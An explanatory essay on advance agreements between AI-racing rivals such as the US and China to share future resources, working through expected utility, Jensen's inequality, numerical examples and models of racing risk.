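# Agreeing to share the future before anyone knows who will win the AI race

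## The proposal and the situation it assumes

An advance power-sharing agreement is a proposed pact between rivals racing to build the most powerful AI. They sign it before any of them knows who will win, and each promises to leave the others a fixed share of what it gains if it wins. The usual example is the United States and China, but the same reasoning applies to competing companies.

Suppose two governments expect AI to put one of them so far ahead that the other can no longer resist it, but neither knows which one will win. Without an agreement, each faces a gamble between nearly everything and nearly nothing. Under the proposal, they agree now on how to divide future resources, for instance half each, and install automated systems to monitor and enforce the division. The government that later pulls ahead has to give up half of what it could have taken. But when they sign, each may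 well prefer a certain half to an even chance of everything, because the first half of the resources is worth more to it than the second.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the fullest treatment of the idea, compares such deals to insurance. A household and an insurer can both gain from a policy signed while the house is standing. Once lightning has struck, no policy can benefit both, because the insurer would only lose money by signing.

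### The basic concepts

Economists call a judgement *ex ante* if it comes before the outcome is known, and *ex post* if it comes afterwards. Fire insurance is a good purchase ex ante even for a family whose house never burns down, although ex post the family has only lost its premiums.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others if it chooses. A state whose AI could disable every rival's weapons before they fired would have one, even if it never did so. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 of advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination".

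The other terms describe how an actor weighs a gamble. A coin toss that brings 100 units of resources on heads and none on tails has an *expected value* of 50 units, which is the sum of each payoff times its probability (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0). *Utility* is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the actor. It need not rise in proportion to resources, but for an actor with *linear value*, each additional unit adds the same utility, so the toss is exactly as good as a guaranteed 50 units.

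With *concave value*, each further unit adds less than the one before. If utility is the square root of resources, for example, 25 units have a utility of 5 and 100 units a utility of 10, so four times the resources are worth only twice as much. The toss then has an average utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as 25 units for certain. Those 25 units are the *certainty equivalent* of the toss, the guaranteed amount that the actor values as much as the gamble. Such an actor is *risk-averse*, meaning that it prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average.

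Now suppose two such actors are on opposite sides of the same coin flip, so that one wins the 100 units exactly when the other gets nothing. Each will sign for any share above 25 units, and they have 100 to divide. Two actors with linear value would each need at least 50, so no agreement could make both better off. The proposal therefore depends on concave value. Forethought's model of two great powers uses a more sharply bending curve and far larger stakes.

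### What a share is a share of

The promised share may be a share of income. A winning company or state would then pay out part of its profits but keep the machines and land that produce them and the armed forces that protect them. The recipient could become very rich and still have no power to object if the winner stopped paying.

It may also be a share of ownership, including ownership of things that nobody owns yet. Forethought imagines permits to capture a fraction of the Sun's energy and fractional titles to stars. The value of a promise of ownership depends on how such titles are created. Governments could auction them, as the United States auctions radio frequencies (its first auction raised more than $600 million), or distribute them equally to citizens. They could also place the resources under common administration and forbid any trade in them. A party's share would then be only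 a say in how the administrators use the resources.

Finally, the parties may divide political or military control, such as territory that the other side may not enter, forces strong enough to hold it, or votes in a joint body. Control can protect the income and the property, but it is much less certain that they can protect control.

Writers on the subject often treat power-sharing and resource-sharing deals as the same thing. Forethought uses the two terms almost interchangeably, although its calculations count only units of resources. The difference affects both what each party would accept and what it could defend afterwards.

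### Origins of the idea

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains an early version of the proposal. Chapter 14 discusses what happens when several projects come close to building AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom argues that competitors in such a race may each sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning, and that collaboration could prevent this and spread the benefits more evenly. Agreement on an even spread may be easier than it looks because people benefit less and less from additional resources. Bostrom thought collaboration should begin early, while nobody knows who will benefit most.

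The problem with starting early is that few people yet regard the project as important. Bostrom therefore suggested a modest interim standard of conduct, the *common good principle*, under which developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The principle assigns no party a definite share, and a winner could claim to honour it while deciding alone what benefits humanity.

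*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a period in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. It argues that some opportunities close before superintelligence exists, so we can't leave every problem except the safety of the AI itself for superintelligence to solve. One such opportunity is for the United States and China to make a binding agreement that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both could have reason to agree in advance, because a guarantee of 20% of power and resources "is valued more than a 20% chance of controlling 100%". Once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has an incentive to share.

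They state the comparison without deriving it, and it does not hold for everyone. An actor with linear utility is indifferent between a guaranteed 20 units and a 20% chance of 100. For an actor with square-root utility, the 20% chance has an average utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as 4 units for certain, so a guaranteed 20 is much better.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a different reason to share. If rivalry threatens the arrival of enormous abundance and cooperation protects it, a competitor may get more from a smaller share of the larger total than it could expect from fighting for everything. This reason holds even for an actor with linear value, but unlike the argument from risk aversion, it requires cooperation to enlarge the total.

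Fin Moorhouse published the full version of the proposal on 13 March 2026 through Forethought, the research organisation where he works. He posted a summary under the name "finm" as *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the work humans can. Moorhouse argues against a common view that societies should put off irreversible commitments until they understand the world after AGI better. He accepts that early commitments are dangerous, but points out that some deals are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. Of the deals he considers, he finds those between major powers the most promising and the hardest to bring about.

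The first replies to the summary concerned what the parties should sign. One reader, OscarD, preferred a jointly built superintelligence to a world divided into two camps that might threaten or fight each other. Michael Dickens wanted the two countries to use any cooperation to delay building superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to do it safely. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles of exchange and letting wiser successors work out the terms. He had some sympathy for the central claim that certain useful deals must be made early, but doubted that anyone had yet identified which deals would be wise.

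### Whether one actor could win nearly everything

The gamble that makes an agreement attractive exists only if one actor could end up with nearly everything and nobody yet knows which actor that would be.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a way to win everything without conquest. With continued growth, industry in space could dwarf industry on Earth, and whoever seized the resources in space first could turn a temporary technological lead into a vast material one. Latecomers would still have to lift everything out of Earth's gravity, while the leader would already be established in space. Beyond the Solar System, the leader could send out small self-building probes, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that settled star systems would be easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first allocation of stars could be permanent. This is speculation about distant technology, and they acknowledge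 that popular portrayals of interstellar war favour the attacker.

The usual objection is that rivals eventually catch up with a technological leader by copying, hiring and investing, as they did with earlier technologies. Tobias Sytsma, at the research institute RAND, built an economic model to find out when this stops being true. He calls this situation a *decisive economic advantage*, in which the lead reinforces itself and the follower cannot restore the balance whatever policy it tries.

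Sytsma models a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them. Let T be the leader's advantage in technology and D its advantage in deployment, that is, in how widely its economy uses AI. After the initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change at these rates:

change in T = aT + βD

change in D = ρT + bD

The numbers a and b describe how each gap changes by itself, and a negative value means that imitation shrinks it. β measures how much developers learn from wide use, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. When a and b are both negative, the lead dies out if a × b is greater than β × ρ and grows if it is smaller. In a scenario that Sytsma calls a scaling wall, a and b are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The follower catches up because a × b is 0.0625 and β × ρ is only 0.005. In his "development flywheel", a and b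 are −0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.9. Here a × b is 0.04 and β × ρ is 0.81, so the lead grows even though each gap would close by itself. If better AI speeds up the making of better AI, a is positive and the lead always grows.

Scarce hardware adds another feedback loop, in which higher income buys more chips and data centres, which allow more deployment. Sytsma ran 4,000 20-year simulations, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and the uncertain quantities drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead disappeared in about a fifth of them, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in about half. Incomes also diverged in the remaining runs, but by year 20 the leader was on average only about 30% richer. A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead disappeared, though it made a hundredfold gap more common.

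These fractions depend on the range of inputs Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the parameter *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which gave five eighths of the runs self-reinforcing AI progress from the start, and those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. A reader who doubts that AI progress feeds on itself that strongly has reason to discount nearly all of these gaps. The other 82 show that extreme divergence is possible without such progress, mostly through the hardware loop. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that its owners can keep it under control.

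A decisive economic advantage is also not the same as a decisive strategic one. Sytsma says that it does not imply the power to coerce, and a country with a hundredth of its rival's income might still have nuclear weapons. The simulations make it plausible that one side could earn nearly all income, but they don't show whether it could take what the other side has.

### Whether the winner is still uncertain

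At the beginning of December 2026, American models were clearly ahead on a prominent index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Qi (2026) reports in the commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models leading again?") that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 each scored 62, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47.

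Two months earlier, the US and China had looked almost level. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet China Daily, put the gap at around 3% on 9 October, the lowest on record. Bloomberg Intelligence had measured a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

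Part of the sudden change comes from Artificial Analysis revising its index at the end of October to add real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that developers cannot see beforehand. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. Qi thinks the new version is fairer because it rewards long independent work over the recall of facts. Estimates of the lag in months also vary. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, but it compared models that anyone can download with closed models, regardless of country.

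On this evidence the United States is the favourite, but the race is still open. It leads by some months today, but the gamble depends on who will be ahead if leads begin to compound. Qi suspects this may be starting, with American companies pulling ahead because their AI increasingly helps to improve itself. That would strengthen the case that one actor can win nearly everything. It would also weaken the case that the winner is unknown, because in Sytsma's model whoever is ahead when the feedback begins gets the self-reinforcing lead.

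## Why a certain share can be worth more than a chance of everything

If one power could win nearly everything and nobody knows which, the case for an early agreement takes only a few steps. Forethought gives its assumptions in running prose. As numbered premises, they are:

1. Without an agreement, one rival will end up with nearly all future resources and the other with nearly none.
2. Neither knows which of them will win, and both put the same odds on each outcome.
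3. Each rival has concave value and ranks gambles by their expected utility.
4. The rivals can divide the resources in any proportion, and dividing them does not shrink the total.
5. Whoever pulls ahead will hand over the agreed share.

Conclusion: at least one division exists that both rivals prefer, ex ante, to the race.

A share here is a fraction of resources. The conclusion doesn't imply that the division is fair or that negotiators will find it.

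The calculations below use a model that assumes rivals agree on their odds of winning and that the winner honors the agreement. Both are serious simplifications. In practice, rivals who each expect to win may find no division that satisfies both, and the winner may prefer to keep what it promised to give away.

Autor (2016), in *Uncertainty, Risk Preference, and Expected Utility Theory*, notes that expected utility theory also requires people to know every possible outcome and its probability, and calls these "strong assumptions". Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but nobody has a record of past races to superintelligence from which to estimate the odds.

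Fearon makes a similar, well-known argument about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asks why states fight when they could agree on a settlement and avoid the losses of war. He assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that states do not enjoy risk, and that they can divide whatever they are fighting over. He thinks the last assumption usually holds, because states can compensate each other with money or with concessions on other matters. The United States, for instance, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. If only one side can have the thing in dispute, the parties could still draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did for construction contracts.

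Drawing lots would spare rivals an AI race, but each side would still face a gamble between everything and nothing. Risk-averse rivals therefore need something they can split easily, such as income. Command of a single AI system that can overpower all others is hard to split.

### The core step: Jensen's inequality

Let R be the uncertain amount of resources that an actor will receive, E[R] the average of that amount, and u(r) the utility of r units. If u is strictly concave and R is not already certain, then

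u(E[R]) > E[u(R)]

The left side is the utility of receiving the average for certain, and the right side is the average utility of the gamble, so the inequality means the actor prefers the certain average to the gamble. It is named after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen, who proved a general version in 1906.

The proof is short. Write m for the average E[R], and draw the straight line that touches the utility curve at m. Each further unit adds less utility than the one before, so the curve lies below this line everywhere except at m itself. If s is the slope of the line, then for every amount r other than m

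u(r) < u(m) + s × (r − m)

Averaging both sides over all the outcomes of the gamble removes the last term, because m is the average of r and so r − m averages to zero. This leaves E[u(R)] < u(m).

According to a theorem in Wolitzky's *Attitudes toward Risk*, an actor is risk-averse about every possible gamble if and only if its utility function is concave. An agreement between rivals requires slightly less, because they face only one gamble. Their utility functions need not be concave everywhere, as long as they prefer getting that gamble's average outcome for certain to taking the gamble.

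So far the inequality covers one actor, and an agreement has to satisfy two. Suppose the winner would control W units and the loser L units, and that the first rival wins with probability p. Without an agreement, the rivals receive on average

first rival: pW + (1 − p)L

second rival: (1 − p)W + pL

These two averages add up to W + L, the total to be divided. The rivals can therefore promise each other these amounts, and by Jensen's inequality each prefers that promise to the race. This works for any p between 0 and 1, even if the rivals have different utility functions. But they must agree on p, because if both were optimistic about winning, the averages they expected would add up to more than the total.

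The rivals also don't need to differ to gain from sharing. Most trade happens because people have different goods or tastes, but Autor points out that risk can create gains from trade even between people with the same goods and tastes.

In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, translated 1954), the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagines two players who each have 100 ducats and stake 50 on a fair game. Each will end up with either 50 or 150 ducats, an average of 100. But by Bernoulli's measure of utility, that prospect is worth less to each player than a certain 87 ducats, so both gain by calling off the game.

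Bernoulli also advises merchants to spread their goods over several ships. A merchant with 4,000 ducats at home ships goods worth 8,000, and one ship in ten sinks. The shipment is worth 6,751 ducats to him if it all travels in one ship and 7,033 if he divides it between two. Two rivals can do even better by agreeing that each will own half of whatever the winner gains. Exactly one of them will win, so neither bears any risk.

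### The two-power example

Forethought puts numbers on the argument. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. If they race, the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall back to 1. Both value resources logarithmically:

u(r) = log₁₀(r)

With a base-10 logarithmic utility function, each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of utility. One unit of resources has a utility of 0, 10 units have a utility of 1, and 10,000 units have a utility of 4. Going from 1 unit to 10 is therefore worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Bernoulli derived logarithmic utility from the assumption that the value of a small gain is inversely proportional to what its owner already has.

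Let p be the probability that the United States wins. Its expected utility from the race is

p × 4 + (1 − p) × 0 = 4p

China's is 4(1 − p). To find the certainty equivalents, we look for the guaranteed amounts with these utilities:

United States: 10^(4p)

China: 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds, each side's expected utility is 2, so its certainty equivalent is 10² = 100 units. Half of the total is 5,000 units, fifty times as much. Both sides would accept any split that gives each of them more than 1% of the total.

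The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received its certainty equivalent:

surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Chance that the US wins | US needs at least | China needs at least | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 units | 100 units | 9,800 units (98%) |
| 90% | 3,981 units | 2.5 units | 6,016 units (60%) |
| 95% | 6,310 units | 1.6 units | 3,689 units (37%) |
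| 99% | 9,120 units | 1.1 units | 879 units (9%) |

The agreement creates no new resources, so the 98% surplus reflects only how little the race is worth to two actors who fear losing this much. Forethought also describes it as the amount that both sides together would give up to secure the deal. At even odds, they could use 9,000 units for monitoring and enforcement, split the remaining 1,000, and still each have five times what they need to accept the deal.

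As the odds become lopsided, the surplus shrinks because the favourite demands more. If the United States had a 99% chance of winning, it would want at least 91% of everything. China would still gain from any share above about 0.01%, so an agreement would remain possible, but almost entirely on American terms.

Half of the resources have a utility of log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7. The United States prefers an even split to the race only if 4p is below 3.7, so p must be below about 0.92. By the same calculation, China prefers an even split only if p is above about 0.08. Outside this range, the two can still agree on an unequal split.

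These limits are surprisingly wide, and Jensen's inequality alone does not explain them. It guarantees only that each side will accept a certain share equal to its own average. With a 90% chance of winning, the American average is about 9,000 units, so the inequality guarantees agreement only on roughly a 90–10 split. If the United States accepted half, it would give up about 4,000 units on average in exchange for certainty. With logarithmic value it would accept, since it would settle for as little as 3,981. A reader who cannot imagine a government making that choice has reason to doubt that a logarithm describes how governments value their share.

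Forethought also divides only 10,000 units, although the winner's 10,000 and the loser's 1 add up to 10,001. The missing unit hardly matters here, but the omission does matter when the loser keeps more.

### How steeply value flattens

The logarithm is one of many concave functions. We can compare them by how much an extra unit is worth to an actor after its resources double. With logarithmic value, it is worth half as much as before. With square-root value, it is worth about 70% as much, and with linear value it is worth the same.

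The mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested the square root as early as 1728, in a letter that Bernoulli quotes. Cramer reasoned that 100 million ducats bring more satisfaction than 10 million, but not ten times more.

If utility is the square root of the units a side holds, winning has a utility of 100 and losing a utility of 1. At even odds the average is 50.5, so each side's certainty equivalent is 50.5², or about 2,550 units. The two sides together need about 5,100 of the 10,000 units to match the gamble, and the surplus falls from 98% to 49%. Both sides now prefer an even split to the gamble only if each has at least a 30% chance of winning.

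If each extra unit is worth as much to a side as the last, sharing creates no surplus, as in the earlier coin toss for 100 units. Unless the odds are even, the side more likely to win would refuse an even split.

A more sharply bending curve has the opposite effect. Wolitzky gives the general rule that an actor with a more concave utility function has an equal or lower certainty equivalent for every gamble. If doubling resources made an extra unit worth only a quarter as much, each side in the two-power example would accept about 2 units instead of racing.

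Each further unit can instead be worth more to someone than the one before. In an example from Autor, a person whose utility is the square of the amount would want about $1.41 to give up an even chance of two dollars or nothing, although that chance pays only a dollar on average. In the two-power example, rivals like this would each demand about 7,070 of the 10,000 units, so no division could satisfy both.

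Such preferences can be sensible. Bernoulli mentions a rich prisoner who owns 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom. A certain 1,000 would leave him in prison, so he might reasonably prefer an even chance of 2,000. A government that believed only complete dominance could keep it safe would be in a similar position.

### How bad losing is

The example also assumes a severe defeat, in which the loser falls from today's 10 units to 1 while its rival becomes a thousand times richer. That fits conquest or a crippling blockade, but not a world in which the winner leaves the loser alone and trades with it.

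Suppose instead that the loser ends up with 1,000 units, which is a tenth of what the winner has but a hundred times what the loser has now. With logarithmic value, losing has a utility of 3 and winning a utility of 4, so at even odds each side's certainty equivalent rises from 100 units to 10^3.5, or about 3,160. The surplus is 37% if the total stays fixed at 10,000 units, and 43% if the loser's 1,000 units count towards the total, which seems more accurate.

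In an intermediate case, the winner would be a hundred times richer than the loser, an income gap that appeared in about half of Sytsma's simulations. A loser with 100 units would still be ten times richer than today. Each side would then need a guaranteed share of 1,000 units to give up its chance of winning.

The table compares these cases, with the total fixed at 10,000 units.

| Value of resources | Loser keeps | Each side needs at even odds | Surplus at even odds | Even split suits both if p is between |
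|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 unit | 100 units | 98% | 8% and 92% |
| Logarithmic | 100 units | 1,000 units | 80% | 15% and 85% |
| Logarithmic | 1,000 units | about 3,160 units | 37% | 30% and 70% |
| Square root | 1 unit | about 2,550 units | 49% | 30% and 70% |
| Linear | 1 unit | about 5,000 units | none | both indifferent at 50% |

Forethought gives a milder example, in which two actors value resources at the square root of the amount they hold. One will end up with 100 units and the other with 25, and each is equally likely to get the larger amount. This gamble has an average utility of 7.5 for each actor, while an equal split gives each 62.5 units, with a utility of about 7.91. The gamble's certainty equivalent is 56.25 units per actor, so the surplus from splitting is only 12.5 units across both actors, a tenth of the total. The agreement is still worthwhile, but the resources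 needed to enforce it could easily cancel out the gain.

Changing one assumption at a time makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a strong favourite, square-root value and a prosperous loser are all plausible and could occur together. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning, both sides have square-root value, and the loser keeps 1,000 units, the surplus is about 840 of 11,000 units, or less than 8%. Even a small fraction of all future resources is an enormous amount, but the surplus would have to pay for inspectors and enforcement systems and make up for the chance that the agreement fails.

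### When the race itself destroys value

In all of these calculations, racing costs nothing. If it does cost something, even rivals with linear value have a reason to agree.

Fearon illustrates this with two parties who must divide $100 or fight over it. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and fighting costs each side $20. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better than fighting, even though neither is averse to risk. Risk aversion widens the range of acceptable splits, and some splits would then be better than fighting even if fighting were free.

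The worst outcome of an AI race could be a catastrophe that leaves nothing to divide. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies as AI progresses from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Faster development leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one company destroys all three companies' stakes. In the main scenario, racing companies get through this period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common speed rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example and presents the numbers as an illustration.

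The risk that racing causes a catastrophe can quickly outweigh everything else. Suppose the two powers in the example have even odds of winning, each values the future in proportion to its share, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, it is worth about 1,250 units to each side on average, while an even split at the slower pace is worth about 4,800. Even rivals whose value rises with the square of their share, who would otherwise gamble, would prefer the split.

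Most of that gain comes from slowing down, which is a separate promise from sharing. But sharing may itself make companies hurry less. Gan separates two reasons for speed: each company wants to win the prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates more than nine tenths of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% if full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. These figures depend on which reason is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference in the first case and 44% in the second.

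*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for rivals deciding when to deploy AGI. When the winner takes everything, fear of coming second pushes them to deploy early. Sharing the proceeds equally removes that pressure, so each can wait until deployment is worth the risk that the AI is misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

Racing may even be worse than having no AGI at all. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when there are enough companies, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

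## Which actors value resources in the way the argument needs

The argument for an early agreement needs rivals who prefer a guaranteed share of resources to a gamble that would give them the same share on average. Forethought assumes that the United States and China have this preference, but gives no evidence. The assumption is hard to judge because actors can be cautious or reckless for several reasons, some of which would lead them to reject an even split.

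### Four reasons to accept or refuse half a galaxy

Suppose a national leader has an even chance of winning a galaxy, counted as 100 units of resources, and will otherwise get none of it. While the race is still open, the rival offers to split the galaxy evenly. If the leader values resources by their square root, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 25 units, as in the earlier coin toss, so a guaranteed 50 is a very good offer.

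But someone can turn down a gamble without having concave value. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* compares two people who both prefer $50 to a coin flip for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he doesn't want to risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory can only represent both preferences with a concave utility curve, although only Alice values the second $50 less than the first.

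Buchak therefore adds a separate measure of how much weight a person gives to a chance of doing better. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one:

value = u(worse) + R(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

In expected utility theory, R(p) is p. In Buchak's theory, people can differ in R just as they differ in u. If R(p) is p², for example, an even chance of a gain gets a weight of only a quarter. A leader who values resources linearly and weights chances this way would accept any certain share above 25 units, as would the leader with square-root value.

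The difference appears when the leaders are already rich. Suppose each owns a hundred other galaxies, or 10,000 units. For the leader with square-root value, each unit in one more galaxy now adds almost as much value as the one before, so this leader would need a guaranteed 49.9 units to give up the gamble. The leader who dislikes risk as such would still accept 25.

Economists usually explain caution by diminishing value alone. The review article *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics* describes several problems with this as an account of how people choose, including one from the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose a person would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, no matter how rich or poor they were. If diminishing value were the only reason, they would also have to refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum at all. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so people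 must refuse small bets for some other reason. Their everyday caution is therefore poor evidence of how quickly additional galaxies would lose value for them.

People also seem to value certainty for its own sake. In a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Yet they also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No set of utilities fits both choices, because both depend on whether an 11% chance of $1 million is better than a 10% chance of $5 million. People who think this way could find an advance agreement much less attractive if they saw even a small chance that the winner would not honor it.

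*Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (Pettigrew 2020) defends the orthodox theory and argues that it can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. The dispute matters little to negotiators, because Bob will sign for the same share whichever theory describes him.

Fear of losing everything is a more specific motive. A leader with an extreme form of this fear ranks options only by their worst possible outcome, a rule known as maximin. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran has extended Buchak's theory to include such preferences. Under this rule, any secure share, even a single star, is better than the race. But if the rival could later use its half of the galaxy to attack, the split has the same worst outcome as the race, and the leader has no reason to sign. Such a leader needs forces that can defend its share more than it needs a large one.

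Finally, the leader may want to have more than the rival. One simple way to write this down is to let the leader lose k units of value for every unit of value that the rival gets:

value = √(own units) − k × √(rival's units)

At even odds, the race is worth 5 × (1 − k) on average and an even split is worth 7.07 × (1 − k). If k is below 1, the split is better, though its advantage shrinks as k grows. If k is above 1, the leader minds the rival's gains more than it enjoys its own. Both values are then negative and the race is less bad, so the leader will gamble even though its value for its own resources is concave.

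A goal that requires a minimum amount of resources, with anything less being worthless, can reverse the argument in the same way. Buying freedom is such a goal for Bernoulli's prisoner. Suppose two rivals are dividing 100 units. If each needs 40, an even split satisfies both. If each needs 60, an even split satisfies neither and no other split satisfies both, so they could only draw lots for who gets enough.

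### Citizens, rulers and states

Self-interested citizens are the actors most likely to value additional resources much less as they gain more. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, half of it would provide about 150 stars for each American, or about 35 for each person in China. Having 300 stars instead of 150 would probably not make an American's life any more comfortable.

Lifespan may be an exception to diminishing returns. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, think that superintelligence could soon lead to technology that frees human life from ageing and most accidents. Energy might then limit how long someone can live. Any mind, biological or digital, uses some energy every year, so the owner of a thousand galaxies, with about a thousand times as much usable energy as the owner of one, could live about a thousand times as long. For someone who values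 every year equally, value is then almost proportional to resources, however quickly luxuries lose their appeal.

Perhaps few people value distant years that highly, though. Suppose someone gives each year of life 1% less weight than the year before. The first thousand years then contain more than 99.99% of the value of living forever, so extra galaxies are nearly worthless to them. Even at a discount of one part in a million per year, almost nothing after the first 20 million years would matter, and the Sun alone will shine for billions of years. So the lifespan argument applies only to people who barely discount the future.

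The hope of a longer life also gives people a reason to care when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom and colleagues point out that those who care a great deal about their own survival may want it soon enough to save them. If an agreement slowed development, an old or sick person could die before then, and no share of future resources would make up for that.

Rulers are harder to predict. They have reasons to accept a secure share, since their personal comfort stops improving at far less wealth than a star's resources, and a ruler who loses the race might also lose office, freedom or life. But rulers have usually beaten rivals to reach the top, so the wish to dominate may be more common among them than among the people they govern. A ruler who expects to fall from power unless the country wins outright has a threshold goal and may gamble. These are guesses based on incentives, because no ruler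 has ever faced a choice with such stakes.

A state needs resources to satisfy its citizens and rulers and to keep itself safe. How much it needs for safety depends on whether attack or defence is easier. If settled star systems are easier to defend than to attack, which MacAskill and Moorhouse raise as a possibility, a state could be safe with half a galaxy, and probably with much less. But if the stronger side can always overrun the weaker, each state will want to be the stronger one, and no division can satisfy both. Whether a government would accept a split could therefore depend on military technology.

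### Companies and their investors

Companies have less reason to be cautious than states, because their owners can protect themselves without an agreement. An investor with equal stakes in two competing companies gets the same return whichever wins, and so will want each company to maximise its average profit, which amounts to valuing resources linearly. Founders and employees often have most of their wealth in one company, so they have more to gain from a deal between rivals. Diversifying protects investors only as long as the winner keeps paying its shareholders, and by then the winner might be more powerful than any court.

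Debt can even make owners prefer the gamble. Suppose a company has borrowed 60 units to build data centres and has an even chance of winning a prize of 100. If it accepts a certain 50 instead, all of the money goes to its creditors and the owners get nothing. If it gambles, the owners keep 40 units half the time, or 20 on average. The creditors would rather have the certain 50, since they would get only 30 on average from the gamble. Whether such a company signs the agreement may therefore depend on whether its owners or its creditors control it.

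### Altruists whose goals grow with resources

An altruist wants resources to help others, so their own comfort doesn't limit how much they want. Whether the value of additional resources levels off depends on the altruist's moral view. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes *bounded* views, which hold that the value of any possible world is below some fixed limit, from *unbounded* views, which set no limit.

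On the unbounded view that he and his co-author Moorhouse find most plausible, the value a civilisation can achieve is roughly proportional to its resources. They estimate that humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible if nobody put the other galaxies to good use. An altruist with this view values resources linearly, so an even split is no better than a race they have even odds of winning.

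MacAskill argues that many bounded views are linear in practice, though they seem more favourable to an agreement. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. Over such a small range the value curve is almost straight, so an altruist would value each extra galaxy almost as much as the last. Value levels off noticeably only on views that count just the difference humanity makes and set the ceiling low enough for humanity to get near it.

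Even an altruist with such a view might refuse to share, because altruists also care about what the rival does with the other half. On some bounded views, good and bad things add up separately, and the first bad things matter most. MacAskill finds that, on one natural way of modelling this, a future loses at least half its potential value if one part in 10²² of its resources goes to bad ends. If the rival would allow some suffering wherever it ruled, an even split would make that suffering certain, while the race would leave an even chance of avoiding it. This altruist might prefer to race, or insist on rules for how both sides use their shares.

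People who value resources linearly can still refuse to gamble. Linear views rank a 0.001% chance of a near-perfect future across the universe, with extinction otherwise, far above a certain, very good future confined to our solar system. But as MacAskill notes, a person can accept that ranking and still think it wrong to take such gambles. An altruist like this resembles Bob and could sign the agreement for the same reason.

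### How actors with linear value can still gain

An actor with linear value can gain by insuring a more cautious actor. In an example from Forethought, future resources will total either 200 units or 20, with equal probability, and Annie and Bob will each get half. Annie has linear value and Bob has logarithmic value. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if the total is 200, and Annie will give Bob 8 units if it is 20.

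| | Large total | Small total | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Bob without the deal | 100 | 10 | about 31.6 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 | about 35.5 |

Bob gives up 11 units on average and is still better off, because the bad outcome is now less severe for him. Annie gains those 11 units on average for taking on his risk, but she may end up with only 2. Splitting everything evenly would not help, because Annie and Bob already have equal shares and the total is uncertain. They can only move the risk to the person who minds it less.

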